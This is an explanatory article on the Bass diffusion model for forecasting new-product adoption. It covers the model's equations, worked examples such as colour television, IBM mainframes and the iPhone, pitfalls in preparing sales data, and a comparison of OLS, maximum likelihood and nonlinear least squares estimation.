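# The Bass diffusion model for forecasting the adoption of new products

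## What the Bass model says and how it works

The Bass diffusion model is an equation for forecasting how many people will buy a new product for the first time, and when. Frank Bass, then a professor at Purdue University, published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), a misprint for *A New Product Growth Model for Consumer Durables*. Diffusion means the spread of something new through a population, and durables are goods that households buy rarely and keep for years, such as refrigerators and television sets. According to *Innovation Diffusion*, Muller and Peres's history of the field, researchers largely ignored the article until 1972, when Bernhardt and Mackenzie questioned its practical value. By 2022 it had more than 10,000 citations.

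The typical user of the Bass model is a manager with a few years of growing sales who must decide now how large a factory to build or how much stock to order. Both decisions depend on how high annual sales will go and when they will peak. Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023), in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*, point out that the manager usually has only five to ten data points, and that a wrong date for the peak also hurts the suppliers of the product's components.

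The Bass model has three parameters. The market potential, m, is the number of people who will ever adopt the product. Adopting means buying it for the first time, so replacements and second units do not count. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance per period that someone who has not yet adopted does so independently of earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, is how much a non-adopter's chance of adopting per period rises as the share of these people who have adopted goes from zero to one.

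### The equation and its solution

Let F(t) be the share of the m eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so that F starts at 0 and climbs towards 1. Bass made one assumption about the people who are still holding out. Their rate of adopting at time t, which statisticians call the hazard, is

h(t) = p + qF(t)

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, holdouts adopt at a rate of 3% a year on launch day, 22% a year once half the market has bought, and close to 41% a year at the very end. The flow of new adopters is this rate multiplied by the share of people who remain:

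dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Multiplying by m gives adoptions per year. As the product spreads, the first bracket grows and the second shrinks, so for most products adoptions rise and then fall.

The equation has an exact solution. Separating the variables and splitting the fraction gives

[1/(p + q)] × [q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] dF = dt

Integrating both sides, with F = 0 at launch, leads to

(p + qF)/(1 − F) = p·e^((p+q)t)

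and solving for F yields the S-shaped cumulative curve:

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t)]

Finding the peak takes only a little more algebra. Multiplied out, the adoption rate is p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola in F, and its top lies where

share adopted at the peak = (q − p)/2q

Substituting that share back into the rate gives the height:

peak adoptions per period = m(p + q)²/4q

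At the same share, (p + qF)/(1 − F) equals q. The integrated equation then reads q = p·e^((p+q)T), so the peak comes at time

T = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

The curve of new adoptions is symmetric around its peak at time T, from launch until time 2T. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, note that the rate at 2T is back at its launch level of pm per period. Few adoptions occur after that.

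### A worked case

Suppose a product has a market potential of one million people, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, close to the averages across products covered by later reviews. The ratio q/p is 12.67 and its natural logarithm is 2.54. Dividing that by p + q, which is 0.41, puts the peak at about 6.2 years after launch. Adoptions then run at about 110,600 a year, and 46% of the eventual adopters have bought. At 12.4 years the rate has fallen back to 30,000 a year, and 92% have bought.

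Someone who has data for only the first few years could overestimate later adoption. About 35,800 people adopt in the first year, 49,300 in the second and 65,400 in the third. A planner who expected growth to continue at the latest rate, 33%, would prepare for roughly 200,000 buyers in the seventh year. The Bass curve peaks that year at just under 110,000.

Changing p or q moves the date and the height by different amounts.

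| Case (m = 1 million) | p | q | Peak, years after launch | Adoptions per year at the peak | Share adopted by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 110,600 | 46% |
| p doubled | 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 127,400 | 42% |
| q doubled | 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 205,300 | 48% |
| Both doubled | 0.06 | 0.76 | 3.1 | 221,200 | 46% |

Doubling either coefficient brings the peak forward by about two years, but the peak's height rises 15% when p doubles and 86% when q doubles. This is because, for p much smaller than q, the height is close to m(q/4 + p/2), and in most durables the q term is by far the larger. Doubling both coefficients makes the same adoption process run twice as fast. Doubling m doubles the height of the peak without changing its date, so a forecaster can predict the date correctly and still order only half the capacity needed.

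All of this assumes that q exceeds p. When q is smaller, the formula for T gives a negative value, so adoptions have no peak after launch and fall from the first day. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) give blockbuster films as the example in *The Bass Model*, a technical note for managers. A film with a million eventual viewers, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1 per week would draw about 342,000 people in its first week and 237,000 in its second.

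### Special cases and forerunners

Setting q to zero removes imitation. The hazard is then constant, F(t) = 1 − e^(−pt), and the same fraction of the people who have not yet bought does so in each period. Fourt and Woodlock used this exponential curve in 1960 to predict the market success of new grocery products. Setting p to zero leaves only imitation, dF/dt = qF(1 − F), and the solution is the logistic curve. The adoption rate is then symmetric about its peak, which occurs when F is one half. Logistic growth cannot start from zero adopters because there would be nobody to imitate, so anyone who fits the curve must choose where to place it in time.

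The logistic is usually named after the economist Edwin Mansfield, who in 1961 studied how firms took up one another's new techniques. The full hazard p + qF also predates Bass. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, credit it to Taga and Isii in statistics (1959), Mansfield, and Coleman in sociology (1964). Bass drew on several such sources, and the reference list of *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* includes Fourt and Woodlock and a book on the mathematics of epidemics. His own contribution was to apply the equation to consumer goods and derive the size and date of the sales peak from it.

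### Who the "innovators" are

The sociologist Everett Rogers supplied much of the vocabulary, which has caused some confusion. He grouped adopters by when they adopt, assuming that adoption times follow a bell curve. Innovators are the first 2.5%, who adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date. Early adopters are the next 13.5%, the early and late majorities are 34% each, and laggards are the last 16%.

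Bass used the word "innovators" differently from Rogers. His equation splits the adoptions at any moment into p(1 − F), which would have happened without any earlier buyers, and qF(1 − F), which depend on them. He called the first group of adopters innovators and the second imitators. Innovators in this sense adopt throughout the product's life. In the worked case they account for all adoptions on launch day, about 15% at the peak, and still about 7% among the very last buyers. Mahajan and colleagues show that innovators' share of all adopters is (p/q)·ln(1 + q/p), which here is 21%, about eight times Rogers's 2.5%. They recommend calling p the coefficient of external influence and q the coefficient of internal influence, because p stands for mass media and other outside sources, and q for contact between people.

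Everyone who has not yet adopted has the same hazard, p + qF, and is subject to both influences at once, so the equation does not divide the market into two types of people. Van den Bulte and Joshi stress that the labels "innovator" and "imitator" can be attached only after people have adopted. A firm that fits the model and finds p = 0.03 has not learned that 3% of its customers are adventurous, and it cannot use the estimate to identify such customers in advance.

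### Eleven durables and a forecast for colour television

Bass tested the equation on the sales histories of eleven consumer durables, estimating its three parameters by regressing each year's sales on cumulative sales and their square. The abstract of *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* reports that the equation, run on past sales, predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. Mahajan and colleagues later tabulated results from his estimates, and adding up the durations in their table gives the fitted time of peak sales for each product.

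| Product | Years of data | p | q/p | Fitted peak, years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white television | 16 | 0.028 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Home freezers | 16 | 0.018 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Steam irons | 12 | 0.029 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| Water softeners | 12 | 0.018 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Automatic coffee makers | 14 | 0.017 | 17.6 | 9.0 |
| Clothes dryers | 14 | 0.017 | 20.7 | 8.1 |
| Record players | 10 | 0.025 | 26.4 | 4.8 |
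| Power lawnmowers | 14 | 0.009 | 36.8 | 10.4 |
| Room air conditioners | 16 | 0.010 | 40.6 | 8.6 |
| Electric bed coverings | 13 | 0.006 | 41.5 | 14.9 |
| Electric refrigerators | 21 | 0.002 | 85.7 | 20.3 |

One equation with three adjustable numbers fits both record players, whose sales peak within five years, and refrigerators, whose sales take twenty. Outside influence accounts for about 26% of adoptions of black and white television and about 5% for refrigerators. But for nine of the eleven products, the fitted peak falls well inside the years of data, so Bass estimated the coefficients from data that already included the downturn in sales. Fitting a peak that is already in the data shows that the curve has the right shape, but it is weak evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the peak beforehand.

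Bass forecast colour television sales in 1966, during a boom and before the outcome was known. The trade paper Merchandising Week (1965) reported that 1,783,952 colour sets were sold in the first nine months of 1965, 121.7% more than a year earlier. In November 1966, Ward (1966) estimated in *The Color Television Industry* that shortages of labour, materials and tubes would hold that year's output to 4.5 to 4.7 million sets. Ward projected 6.5 to 7.0 million for 1967 and thought that smaller, cheaper sets could push the volume higher.

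Bass had three annual figures, for 1964, 1965 and 1966. In a 2004 commentary quoted by Krishnan and colleagues, he recalled forecasting a peak of 6.7 million sets in 1968. Ward had projected about that level for 1967, so the two forecasts differed mainly in what would happen after that year. The industry was counting on further growth and had capacity for 14 million picture tubes, more than twice Bass's peak. In *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile on the website of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, Bass recalls receiving angry calls and letters, with those from Wall Street especially nasty.

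Sales did peak in 1968, at a level Bass described as slightly below his forecast. Some manufacturers went out of business and shipped their machinery to South America.

The story made the model's reputation, but it deserves some skepticism. With three data points and three unknowns, no data remained to check the fit. It is also a single success, known mostly from the forecaster's own recollections. And people at the time had other explanations for the slowdown. Time's *Color TV* reported that manufacturers had expected to sell more than 7 million sets in 1967 and had then cut the estimate by a million. They and their dealers blamed nervous consumers, tight money and the threat of higher taxes, while the magazine thought the biggest reason was the high price of a set. First-half sales rose 65% at Philco-Ford, which offered a set for $299.

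Household figures also raise a doubt about Bass's forecast for the years after the peak. *Color TV's 60th anniversary* (2011), a post on a personal blog, reports that roughly a quarter of American households had colour sets in January 1968 and a third in January 1969. The source is weak, but it allows a rough check. The fitted curves for Bass's eleven durables all peak when 44% to 49% of eventual adopters have bought. If colour television followed the same pattern and first purchases peaked in 1968, between about half and three quarters of American households would eventually have owned colour sets. A higher final share would mean that Bass got the date of the peak right but forecast too quick a decline in first purchases after it.

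### What the equation leaves out

The Bass model can forecast adoption from three numbers because it makes simplifying assumptions. Lilien and colleagues list most of them, along with the kinds of model that relax them.

- The market potential m is fixed at launch. In practice a falling price or a growing population brings in buyers who were never part of the original m.
- Each adopter buys once. Sales figures, though, mix first purchases with replacements and second sets, and the mixture gets worse as a product ages.
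- All consumers are alike and all are in contact with one another. Muller and Peres observe that social influence therefore starts at once, whereas real products often sit for years before sales take off. Regulators approved the colour standard that won out in 1953, and by the blog's figures there were still only 1.62 million colour sets in January 1964.
- There is one seller, or at least the equation treats the whole product category as one, with no rival brands and no newer generation to draw buyers away.
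- Price and advertising do not appear. Motorola cut its suggested price for a 20-inch colour set from $429 to $329 for the 1968 season, and nothing in p, q or m would register the change.
- Word of mouth is always favourable, and q keeps the same value from the first buyer to the last.

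## Preparing the sales data

The Bass equation describes first purchases, counted from the launch date in periods of equal length. Few sales series meet these conditions. Companies and statistical offices mostly report all units sold rather than first purchases, the record often begins when the product is already selling well, and monthly figures vary with the seasons. Each of these mismatches biases the estimates of m, p and q, usually without worsening the fit, so a forecaster has to check for them before fitting the model.

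### Adoptions or units

If every owner in the worked case, with its market of one million people, replaces the product after five years, first purchases still peak in the seventh year. Unit sales keep rising because the earliest buyers are buying again, from 159,100 in the seventh year to 171,600 in the ninth and 199,100 in the eleventh. After ten years, 813,000 people have bought 1.14 million units. Fitting the Bass model to this series will give an m above the true one million and a peak that comes too late. In later years the forecast becomes too low, because replacements keep unit sales at about 200,000 a year while the fitted curve falls towards zero.

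Purchases of second units have the same effect. Peers, Fok and Franses (2012), in *Modeling Seasonality in New Product Diffusion*, fitted several versions of the model to monthly sales of flat-screen televisions in ten European markets. For the United Kingdom, their main model gave an estimate for m of 49.8 million sets. The country had roughly 26 million households at the time, so the estimate may be a fair forecast of sets sold, but it cannot be the number of households that adopt.

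Surveys that ask people whether they own the product come closer to counting adopters, but they add sampling error. Peers's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Econometric Advances in Diffusion Models*, shows that the variance of measured ownership is the ownership share times one minus that share, divided by the number of respondents. With 500 respondents and 20% ownership, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two such surveys has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so they can miss a year of real growth or even show ownership falling. Where no survey exists, a forecaster can estimate replacement purchases from the product's typical life and subtract them from sales. Until the first units wear out, there is little to subtract except purchases of second units. Some later models include repeat purchases directly, mostly for products that come in successive generations.

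### The starting date

Suppose that a share F₀ of the eventual adopters bought before the record begins, and that the analyst, unaware of them, starts the cumulative count at zero. The market that remains is m(1 − F₀) people. If G is the share of these people who have adopted since the record began, then F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)G, and their hazard is

p + qF = (p + qF₀) + q(1 − F₀)G

This is again a Bass model, with different parameters:

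p′ = p + qF₀, q′ = q(1 − F₀), m′ = m(1 − F₀)

The shortened series therefore fits a Bass curve exactly as well as the full one, but the estimate of p is too high and the estimates of q and m are too low, which is called left-truncation bias. If the first three years of the worked case are missing, F₀ is 15% and the estimates become p = 0.087, q = 0.323 and m = 849,500.

Starting the sales record three years after launch does little harm to the forecast for the product itself. The shifted curve peaks 3.2 years into the record, which is the correct date, 6.2 years after launch. But if someone uses the coefficients to forecast a new product, the predicted peak falls 3.2 years after that product's launch instead of 6.2. Of the three estimates, p is the most sensitive to missing early sales. Researchers often date a launch to the year in which sales first reach 1% to 3% of their peak or their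 total. For a slow-starting product with p = 0.002 and q = 0.2, leaving out the first 3% of adopters raises the estimate of p to 0.008, four times its true value.

Frank Bass himself returned to this problem, as co-author of Jiang, Bass and Bass (2006), *The Virtual Bass Model and the Left-Hand Data-Truncation Bias*. Peers and colleagues, whose television data also lack the first months, cite that article for a practical rule: with nonlinear least squares, a fitting method that works directly on the S-shaped curve, it is enough to know how many months have passed since launch. The algebra above shows why. The sum p + q survives truncation unchanged, and if the record begins τ years after launch, the true ratio is

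q/p = (q′/p′)·e^((p+q)τ)

In the example, the corrected ratio q/p is 3.70 × e^(0.41 × 3) = 12.67, which is the original value. The ratio and the sum p + q determine p and q, and m can then be calculated. This correction is impossible without a launch date, because any τ fits the recorded sales equally well.

Sometimes early sales data exist but are less detailed than later data, such as two annual totals followed by monthly figures. Peers found that dropping the annual totals, or spreading them evenly over the months, biases the estimates. Combining the monthly figures into annual totals avoids the bias but loses the monthly detail.

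### The length of a period

Because p and q are rates per period, their values depend on the length of the period. In the worked case, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year become 0.0075 and 0.095 per quarter. The market potential does not change. The formula for the time of peak sales gives 24.8 quarters, which equals 6.2 years.

Coarse data also cause a bias that no conversion removes. Bass's regression explains each period's sales by the cumulative total at the start of the period, as if the hazard stayed constant throughout the period. In the worked case, the regression equation sets first-year sales at pm, or 30,000, but the true number is 35,800 because people who buy in spring already influence those who buy in autumn. Late in the product's life, the equation overstates sales instead. With a hazard of 0.41 a year, 34% of the people who have not yet bought do so within a year, not 41%, because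 their number shrinks during the year. Running the regression on fifteen years of noise-free annual sales from the worked case gives p = 0.041, q = 0.356 and m = 985,000, which put the peak at 5.5 years.

Peers ran the same kind of test with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 and also found that estimates from annual data were too high for p, too low for q and nearly right for m. The bias appeared once the data were coarser than monthly. Nonlinear least squares recovered the true values at every frequency in this noise-free test, because it compares each period's sales with the growth of the curve over the whole period, m[F(t) − F(t − 1)].

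Earlier studies disagreed about how aggregating sales over time affects q. Putsis (1996), in *Temporal Aggregation in Diffusion Models of First-Time Purchase*, estimated the model for five durables on annual, quarterly and monthly data. Franses, Non and colleagues (2003), in *Yet another look at temporal aggregation in diffusion models of first-time purchase*, showed that aggregation raises p and, "at least in theory", lowers q, which contradicted Putsis's result on q. Peers and colleagues report that both articles still favour finer data, and add that a handful of annual figures is too little information to estimate three parameters.

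### Seasons, shortages and shop stock

Sales data recorded at shorter intervals show seasonal variation. In the flat-screen series, which run from February 2004 to the start of 2010, British sales were 89% above the monthly average in December and 31% below it in April. Dutch sales peaked in January.

Ignoring seasonality does more harm when the data cover less of the diffusion curve. Peers and colleagues found that a plain Bass model works well when the data cover the whole diffusion, since the symmetry of the curve helps to separate it from the seasonal swings, but gives biased estimates when the series stops earlier. Their television data end near the peak. The plain model put that peak only a month or two later than the seasonal models did, and its estimate of the market potential m was often 3% to 7% higher. For France, it estimated m at 40.9 million sets, compared with 38.2 million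 from the seasonal model.

The obvious correction for the Christmas peak, multiplying the Bass curve by a factor for December and leaving the other months unchanged, can do more harm than leaving the peak uncorrected. The curve then describes only ordinary months, and the extra Christmas sales push total sales above m. For the United Kingdom, this version gave an m of 40.4 million sets, about a fifth below the main model's 49.8 million. The main model assumes that December's extra buyers would otherwise have bought in other months, and subtracts their purchases from those months.

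A shortage, like the one that held back colour television in 1966, also distorts the sales curve. People who cannot get a set buy later, so recorded sales flatten while demand is still growing. A forecaster who takes the flattening for saturation will set m too low and the peak too early. Where a firm has order books, they are a better guide to demand in such periods than sales.

Shipments to shops exceed purchases while shops build up stock. If shops in the worked case hold eight weeks of sales, manufacturers ship 42,200 units in the first year, but customers buy only 35,800. The gap almost closes near the peak, when stocks stop growing. The error from using shipments to measure purchases is therefore concentrated in the early figures, which affect the estimate of p most.

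### The iPhone

*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a web chapter with worked code, contains a regression on 35 quarters of iPhone sales that runs into nearly all of these problems. The quarters are those of Apple's fiscal year. The first, labelled the third quarter of 2007, covers just two days of sales, and the last, labelled the first quarter of 2016, is the Christmas season of 2015. With quarterly sales s and cumulative sales S in millions of phones, the fitted equation is

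s = 3.696 + 0.1130·S − 0.00005508·S²

In the Bass model the three coefficients, here b₀, b₁ and b₂, stand for pm, q − p and −q/m. Hence p = b₀/m and q = −b₂m. Putting both into b₁ = q − p gives a quadratic equation in m:

b₂m² + b₁m + b₀ = 0, so m = [−b₁ ± √(b₁² − 4b₀b₂)] / 2b₂

The chapter's text has 2b₁ in the denominator by mistake, which would yield a market of about 16,000 phones. The code has the correct 2b₂. The calculation then goes as follows:

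1. The term under the root is 0.012769 + 0.000814 = 0.013583, and its root is 0.11655.
2. The two solutions for m are −32 and 2,084. Only the positive one makes sense, so m is 2,084 million phones.
3. p = 3.696/2,084 = 0.0018 per quarter.
4. q = 0.00005508 × 2,084 = 0.115 per quarter.
5. The peak comes at ln(0.1148/0.00177)/0.1165 = 35.8 quarters.

The equation accounts for 87% of the variation in quarterly sales. Its predicted peak, quarter 36, falls in the iPhone's ninth year, the same year in which Krishnan and colleagues put the observed peak.

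The chapter presents these quarterly coefficients for comparison with Bass's annual ones for other products. Read as an annual figure, q = 0.115 suggests unusually weak imitation, but it converts to 0.46 a year, above the average of about 0.38. The regression also does not adjust for seasonality, although sales rose from 39 million in one quarter to 74 million in the next. The cumulative total on the right-hand side includes the current quarter's sales, so a strong Christmas raises both sides of the equation.

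The estimate of m is much too low. Apple passed one billion iPhones in July 2016 and three billion nine years later, according to 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook* (2025). Three billion is 44% more than the 2,084 million that the model predicts for all time. Apple averaged about 55 million phones a quarter over those nine years, close to the fitted peak of 62 million, but the fitted curve falls to about 3 million a quarter by mid-2025. Apple's totals count shipments rather than purchases. iDownloadBlog quotes Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, as saying "We shipped the 3 billionth iPhone". But unsold stock in shops is far too small to explain a gap of 900 million phones.

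Phone sales include replacements as well as first purchases. Three billion phones sold could mean that 600 million people bought five each or that 1.5 billion bought two each, and the sales series would be the same. The regression cannot distinguish new customers from returning ones, so it cannot give the number of adopters, however closely the curve fits the sales. Up to 2015, first purchases and upgrades grew together, so a single S-shaped curve could fit their sum. After that, upgrades kept sales up, and the model has no term for them.

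### A checklist before fitting

- Establish whether the series counts first purchases, all units sold or shipments to shops. Remove replacements and second units, or use ownership surveys.
- Compare any estimate of m with the number of people or households that could own the product.
- Find the launch date. If the record starts later, build the number of missing periods into the fit.
- Check that the first period is a full one.
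- Write the period next to every p and q, and convert before comparing products.
- Use the finest data available, and fit the growth of the curve over each period.
- Make seasonal effects cancel out over the year.
- Mark the periods in which shortages or stock-building moved the figures.

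## Estimating the parameters from a sales series

Three classical methods estimate p, q and m from a clean series of first purchases: ordinary least squares (OLS), which Bass used in 1969, maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), from 1982, and nonlinear least squares (NLS), from 1986. All three fit the same curve, but they differ in how they handle growth within a period and in what they assume about the errors, the gaps between actual sales and the curve. The assumptions about errors largely determine how much a forecaster can trust the estimates.

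### Ordinary least squares

Let s(t) be the number of adoptions in period t and S(t − 1) the total before that period. Multiplying the hazard by the number of people who remain gives a regression on past cumulative sales and their square:

s(t) = pm + (q − p)·S(t − 1) − (q/m)·S(t − 1)² + error

A spreadsheet can estimate the three coefficients b₀, b₁ and b₂, and the forecaster then solves for m, p and q as in the iPhone calculation. *Statistical Model for the Diffusion of Innovation and Its Applications* (Liu, 2002) lists the method's main drawbacks.

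Cumulative sales and their square rise together, with a correlation of 0.96 over the first six years of the worked case. This leaves little information for separating their effects in the regression, and one irregular year can give a coefficient the wrong sign. If b₂ comes out positive along with b₀ and b₁, no positive m solves b₂m² + b₁m + b₀ = 0, so the regression gives no estimate of the market size.

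Colour television, the product that made the Bass model famous, is an example. *On Parameter Estimation in the Bass Model by Nonlinear Least Squares Fitting* (Marković and Jukić, 2013) reprints a series with sales of 0.75, 1.48, 2.65 and 5.12 million sets for 1963 to 1966. Growth sped up in 1966, so OLS on these four figures gives a positive b₂. Adding 1967 makes b₂ negative, as it should be, and yields a market potential of 17.9 million sets, which cumulative sales passed during 1968. Bass may have had somewhat different figures when he made his forecast in 1966.

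OLS also gives standard errors for b₀, b₁ and b₂ but not directly for p, q and m, which are nonlinear functions of those coefficients. The time-interval bias described earlier remains, and it makes the estimated peak too early.

Forecasts more than one period ahead have a further, smaller bias, which Franses (2003) derives in *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*. To forecast the second year, the analyst has to add the first year's forecast to the cumulative total, and the regression squares any error it contains. The regression curve is a parabola that bends downward, so sales averaged over many possible totals are lower than sales at the average total. The simple forecast is therefore too high, by (q/m)σ² two periods ahead, where σ² is the variance of the errors. Franses describes the bias as downward, but it should be upward. Simulating thousands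 of possible sales paths and averaging them removes the bias.

### Maximum likelihood

Schmittlein and Mahajan (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, got rid of the time-interval bias by working with the growth of the S-shaped curve over each whole period. They took each person's adoption date to be a random draw from the Bass distribution. Suppose there are M people, of whom a share c will eventually adopt, so that m = cM. A given person adopts in period t with probability c[F(t) − F(t − 1)], and has still not adopted when the data stop at time T with probability 1 − cF(T). The likelihood of the whole series is then

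L = [1 − cF(T)]^(M − S(T)) × ∏ {c[F(t) − F(t − 1)]}^s(t)

with the product running over periods 1 to T. A computer searches for the p, q and c that make L as large as possible. The first factor covers the people who have not bought by the end of the data. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, print a version that a reader should not copy, because it counts the last period's buyers both as adopters and as people still holding out.

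Schmittlein and Mahajan compared the method with OLS on eight innovations and found that it fitted better and gave better one-step-ahead forecasts. The method also gives approximate standard errors. They acknowledge that it assumes people's adoption dates are independent draws. Under this assumption, imitation affects only the shape of F, so a chance rise in the number of buyers one year doesn't make anyone more likely to buy the next.

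Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, objected that maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) seriously understates the standard errors. The likelihood allows only for sampling error, the random variation in which individuals buy in which period, and in a large market this variation nearly averages out. In the worked case, about 35,800 of a million people adopt in the first year, and if they decide independently, the standard deviation of that number is only 186, or 0.5%. Real sales deviate from a smooth curve by far more, because a recession or a price cut affects thousands of buyers at once. Langrené and colleagues list narrower confidence intervals as an advantage of MLE, but with national sales figures the intervals are narrower mostly because they leave out the larger source of error. With a survey of a few hundred households,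 sampling error is large enough to matter, and the method's standard errors are easier to believe.

### Nonlinear least squares

Srinivasan and Mason kept the interval form of the curve and added an error term that stands for everything the model leaves out:

s(t) = m[F(t) − F(t − 1)] + error

Nonlinear least squares (NLS) estimates p, q and m by minimizing the sum of squared differences between actual and fitted sales. Its standard errors reflect how widely actual sales scatter around the fitted curve. Srinivasan and Mason found that NLS and maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) fitted and predicted about equally well, so the advantage of NLS was its standard errors.

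NLS became the standard after Mahajan, Mason and Srinivasan compared it with OLS, MLE and a simple algebraic method in 1986. According to Marković and Jukić, they concluded that NLS gave better predictions and more valid standard errors on the seven series they used. Each of the three researchers had helped develop at least one of the procedures. Marković and Jukić refitted the same seven series by NLS, and the peaks in the table are calculated from their estimates.

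| Series | Years of data | p | q | Fitted peak, years | Adopters so far, as % of estimated m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 13 | 0.0094 | 0.375 | 9.6 | 77% |
| Colour televisions | 8 | 0.0185 | 0.616 | 5.5 | 82% |
| Clothes dryers | 13 | 0.0136 | 0.327 | 9.3 | 76% |
| Ultrasound | 14 | 0.0013 | 0.621 | 9.9 | 100% |
| Mammography | 14 | 0.0004 | 0.861 | 8.9 | 107% |
| Foreign language programme | 12 | 0.0019 | 0.697 | 8.5 | 96% |
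| Accelerated programme | 12 | 0.0007 | 0.928 | 7.7 | 100% |

For mammography, the estimated market potential, m, is 111 adopters, although 119 had already adopted. Least squares can produce this result because it fits the curve only to each year's sales, not to the running total. The analyst therefore has to impose a lower limit on m.

The case for forecasting with NLS is weaker than its status suggests. Franses held back the last two observations of twelve published series, including colour television and CT scanners, and forecast them with several versions of the model. One step ahead, NLS had a smaller squared error than OLS on eight of the twelve series. Two steps ahead, its error was smaller on only five, and was typically 59% larger than that of OLS. With just one pair of forecasts per series, the result could easily have gone the other way, but it does not support the idea that the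 better estimator always forecasts better.

### What the choice costs: IBM mainframes

Liu fitted the Bass model to four generations of IBM mainframe computers with both methods. The peak times below follow from the estimates.

| Generation | p, OLS | p, NLS | q, OLS | q, NLS | m, OLS | m, NLS | Peak, OLS | Peak, NLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (vacuum tubes) | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.557 | 0.658 | 15,799 | 15,682 | 4.5 years | 5.6 years |
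| Second (transistors) | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.455 | 0.608 | 88,246 | 84,500 | 5.5 years | 7.0 years |
| 360 family | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.439 | 0.514 | 133,858 | 134,293 | 4.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 370 family | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.486 | 0.435 | 79,765 | 92,303 | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |

For the first generation, the OLS and NLS estimates of the market potential differ by less than 1%, and Liu judged that every procedure gave a very good fit to the size and timing of the peak. But the OLS estimate of p is two and a half times the NLS estimate. A manufacturer who relied on OLS would expect sales to start falling in the middle of the fifth year, more than a year before the NLS curve peaks. If the NLS dates are right, OLS puts the peak between one and one and a half years too early in all four generations.

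The time-interval bias explains nearly all of this. When OLS is run on ten noise-free annual totals generated from the first generation's NLS estimates, it puts the peak at 4.4 years. The bias is larger than in the worked case because mainframes spread faster, so more of the adoption happens within each year.

For the 370 family, NLS gives a standard error of 17,610 on a market of 92,303, so the 16% gap between the two estimates of m is well within the margin of error. OLS alone would give an analyst 79,765 with no warning of this uncertainty. OLS also gives no warning for a series of only four observations, which Liu took from a survey of American families' finances to forecast sales of cash-machine cards. The OLS estimate of the market was 208,602. The NLS estimate was 235,270 with a standard error of 419,716, so the data do not determine the market size.

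Some analysts instead fit the cumulative curve mF(t) to cumulative sales. Langrené and colleagues write the NLS criterion this way, although Srinivasan and Mason fitted the sales of each period. Fitting cumulative sales gives much smaller standard errors. For first-generation mainframes, the standard error of m falls from 292 to 44. Guseo and Mortarino, in *Modeling Competition Between Two Pharmaceutical Drugs Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, also got smaller standard errors for every parameter from cumulative data. Much of this improvement is illusory because one year's error stays in every later total. Neighbouring errors are therefore nearly the same, but the usual formula treats each total as independent evidence. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated and close to 0 when each one nearly repeats the last, was 0.08 in Guseo and Mortarino's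 cumulative fit.

### Errors that pull back to the curve

Suppose a recession leaves one year's sales 20,000 below the Bass curve. Under NLS, expected sales in every later year stay the same, so the forecast never recovers those 20,000 sales. Under OLS, next year's forecast is recalculated from the lower cumulative total, which recovers some of the lost sales. Neither method accounts for a slump that lasts into a second year, as recessions often do.

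Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, rebuilt the statistical model around this point. In their version the Bass equation gives a target rate of sales. Actual sales wander away from the target and then drift back to it:

s(t) − s(t − 1) = α × {[p + qS(t − 1)/m] × [m − S(t − 1)] − s(t − 1)} + error

The new parameter α is the speed at which sales return to the target. If last year's sales were 80,000, the target is 100,000 and α is 0.5, the forecast for this year is 90,000. With α = 1, the equation is Bass's own regression. To estimate α, the analyst adds last period's sales to the OLS regression as a fourth term with coefficient b₃. Then α = 1 − b₃, and the analyst divides b₀, b₁ and b₂ by α and uses the results to calculate p, q and m in the usual way.

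Boswijk and Franses also let the errors grow with sales, so they are small near launch and near the end and largest around the peak. Plain NLS gives a miss of 10,000 units the same weight in the first year of the worked case, when it is 28% of sales, as at the peak, when it is 9%. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error is proportional to the previous period's sales, so dividing the whole equation by those sales makes it the same size in every period.

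Boswijk and Franses show that the t-statistics in this model, each an estimate divided by its standard error, do not follow a t-distribution, even approximately. Practitioners therefore can't rely on the usual rule that a value above about 2 is significant. That rule assumes that estimates become steadily more precise as data accumulate. The intuition, from Guseo and Mortarino, is that this fails here because a diffusion ends. In the worked case, 99.6% of the eventual adopters have bought by year 20, so another twenty years of data would add almost no information about p and q.

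In Boswijk and Franses's simulations, both OLS and Srinivasan and Mason's NLS seriously overstated the precision of the estimates, and some parameters were substantially biased. Twelve series on the spread of compact discs showed the same type of bias, and Boswijk and Franses's own model forecast these series more accurately. Their earlier working paper, *The Econometrics Of The Bass Diffusion Model* (2002), had also found that precision was overstated, and it applied the competing versions to monthly data on installed cash machines.

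Franses points out that simulations tend to favour whichever model generated the artificial data, so his test on twelve real series carries more weight. Including last period's sales gave the best average rank for forecasts one step ahead, 2.2 against 2.5 for NLS and 3.1 for OLS. Two steps ahead, its rank was 3.8, behind plain OLS at 2.8, so last period's sales apparently help to predict the next period but not the one after.

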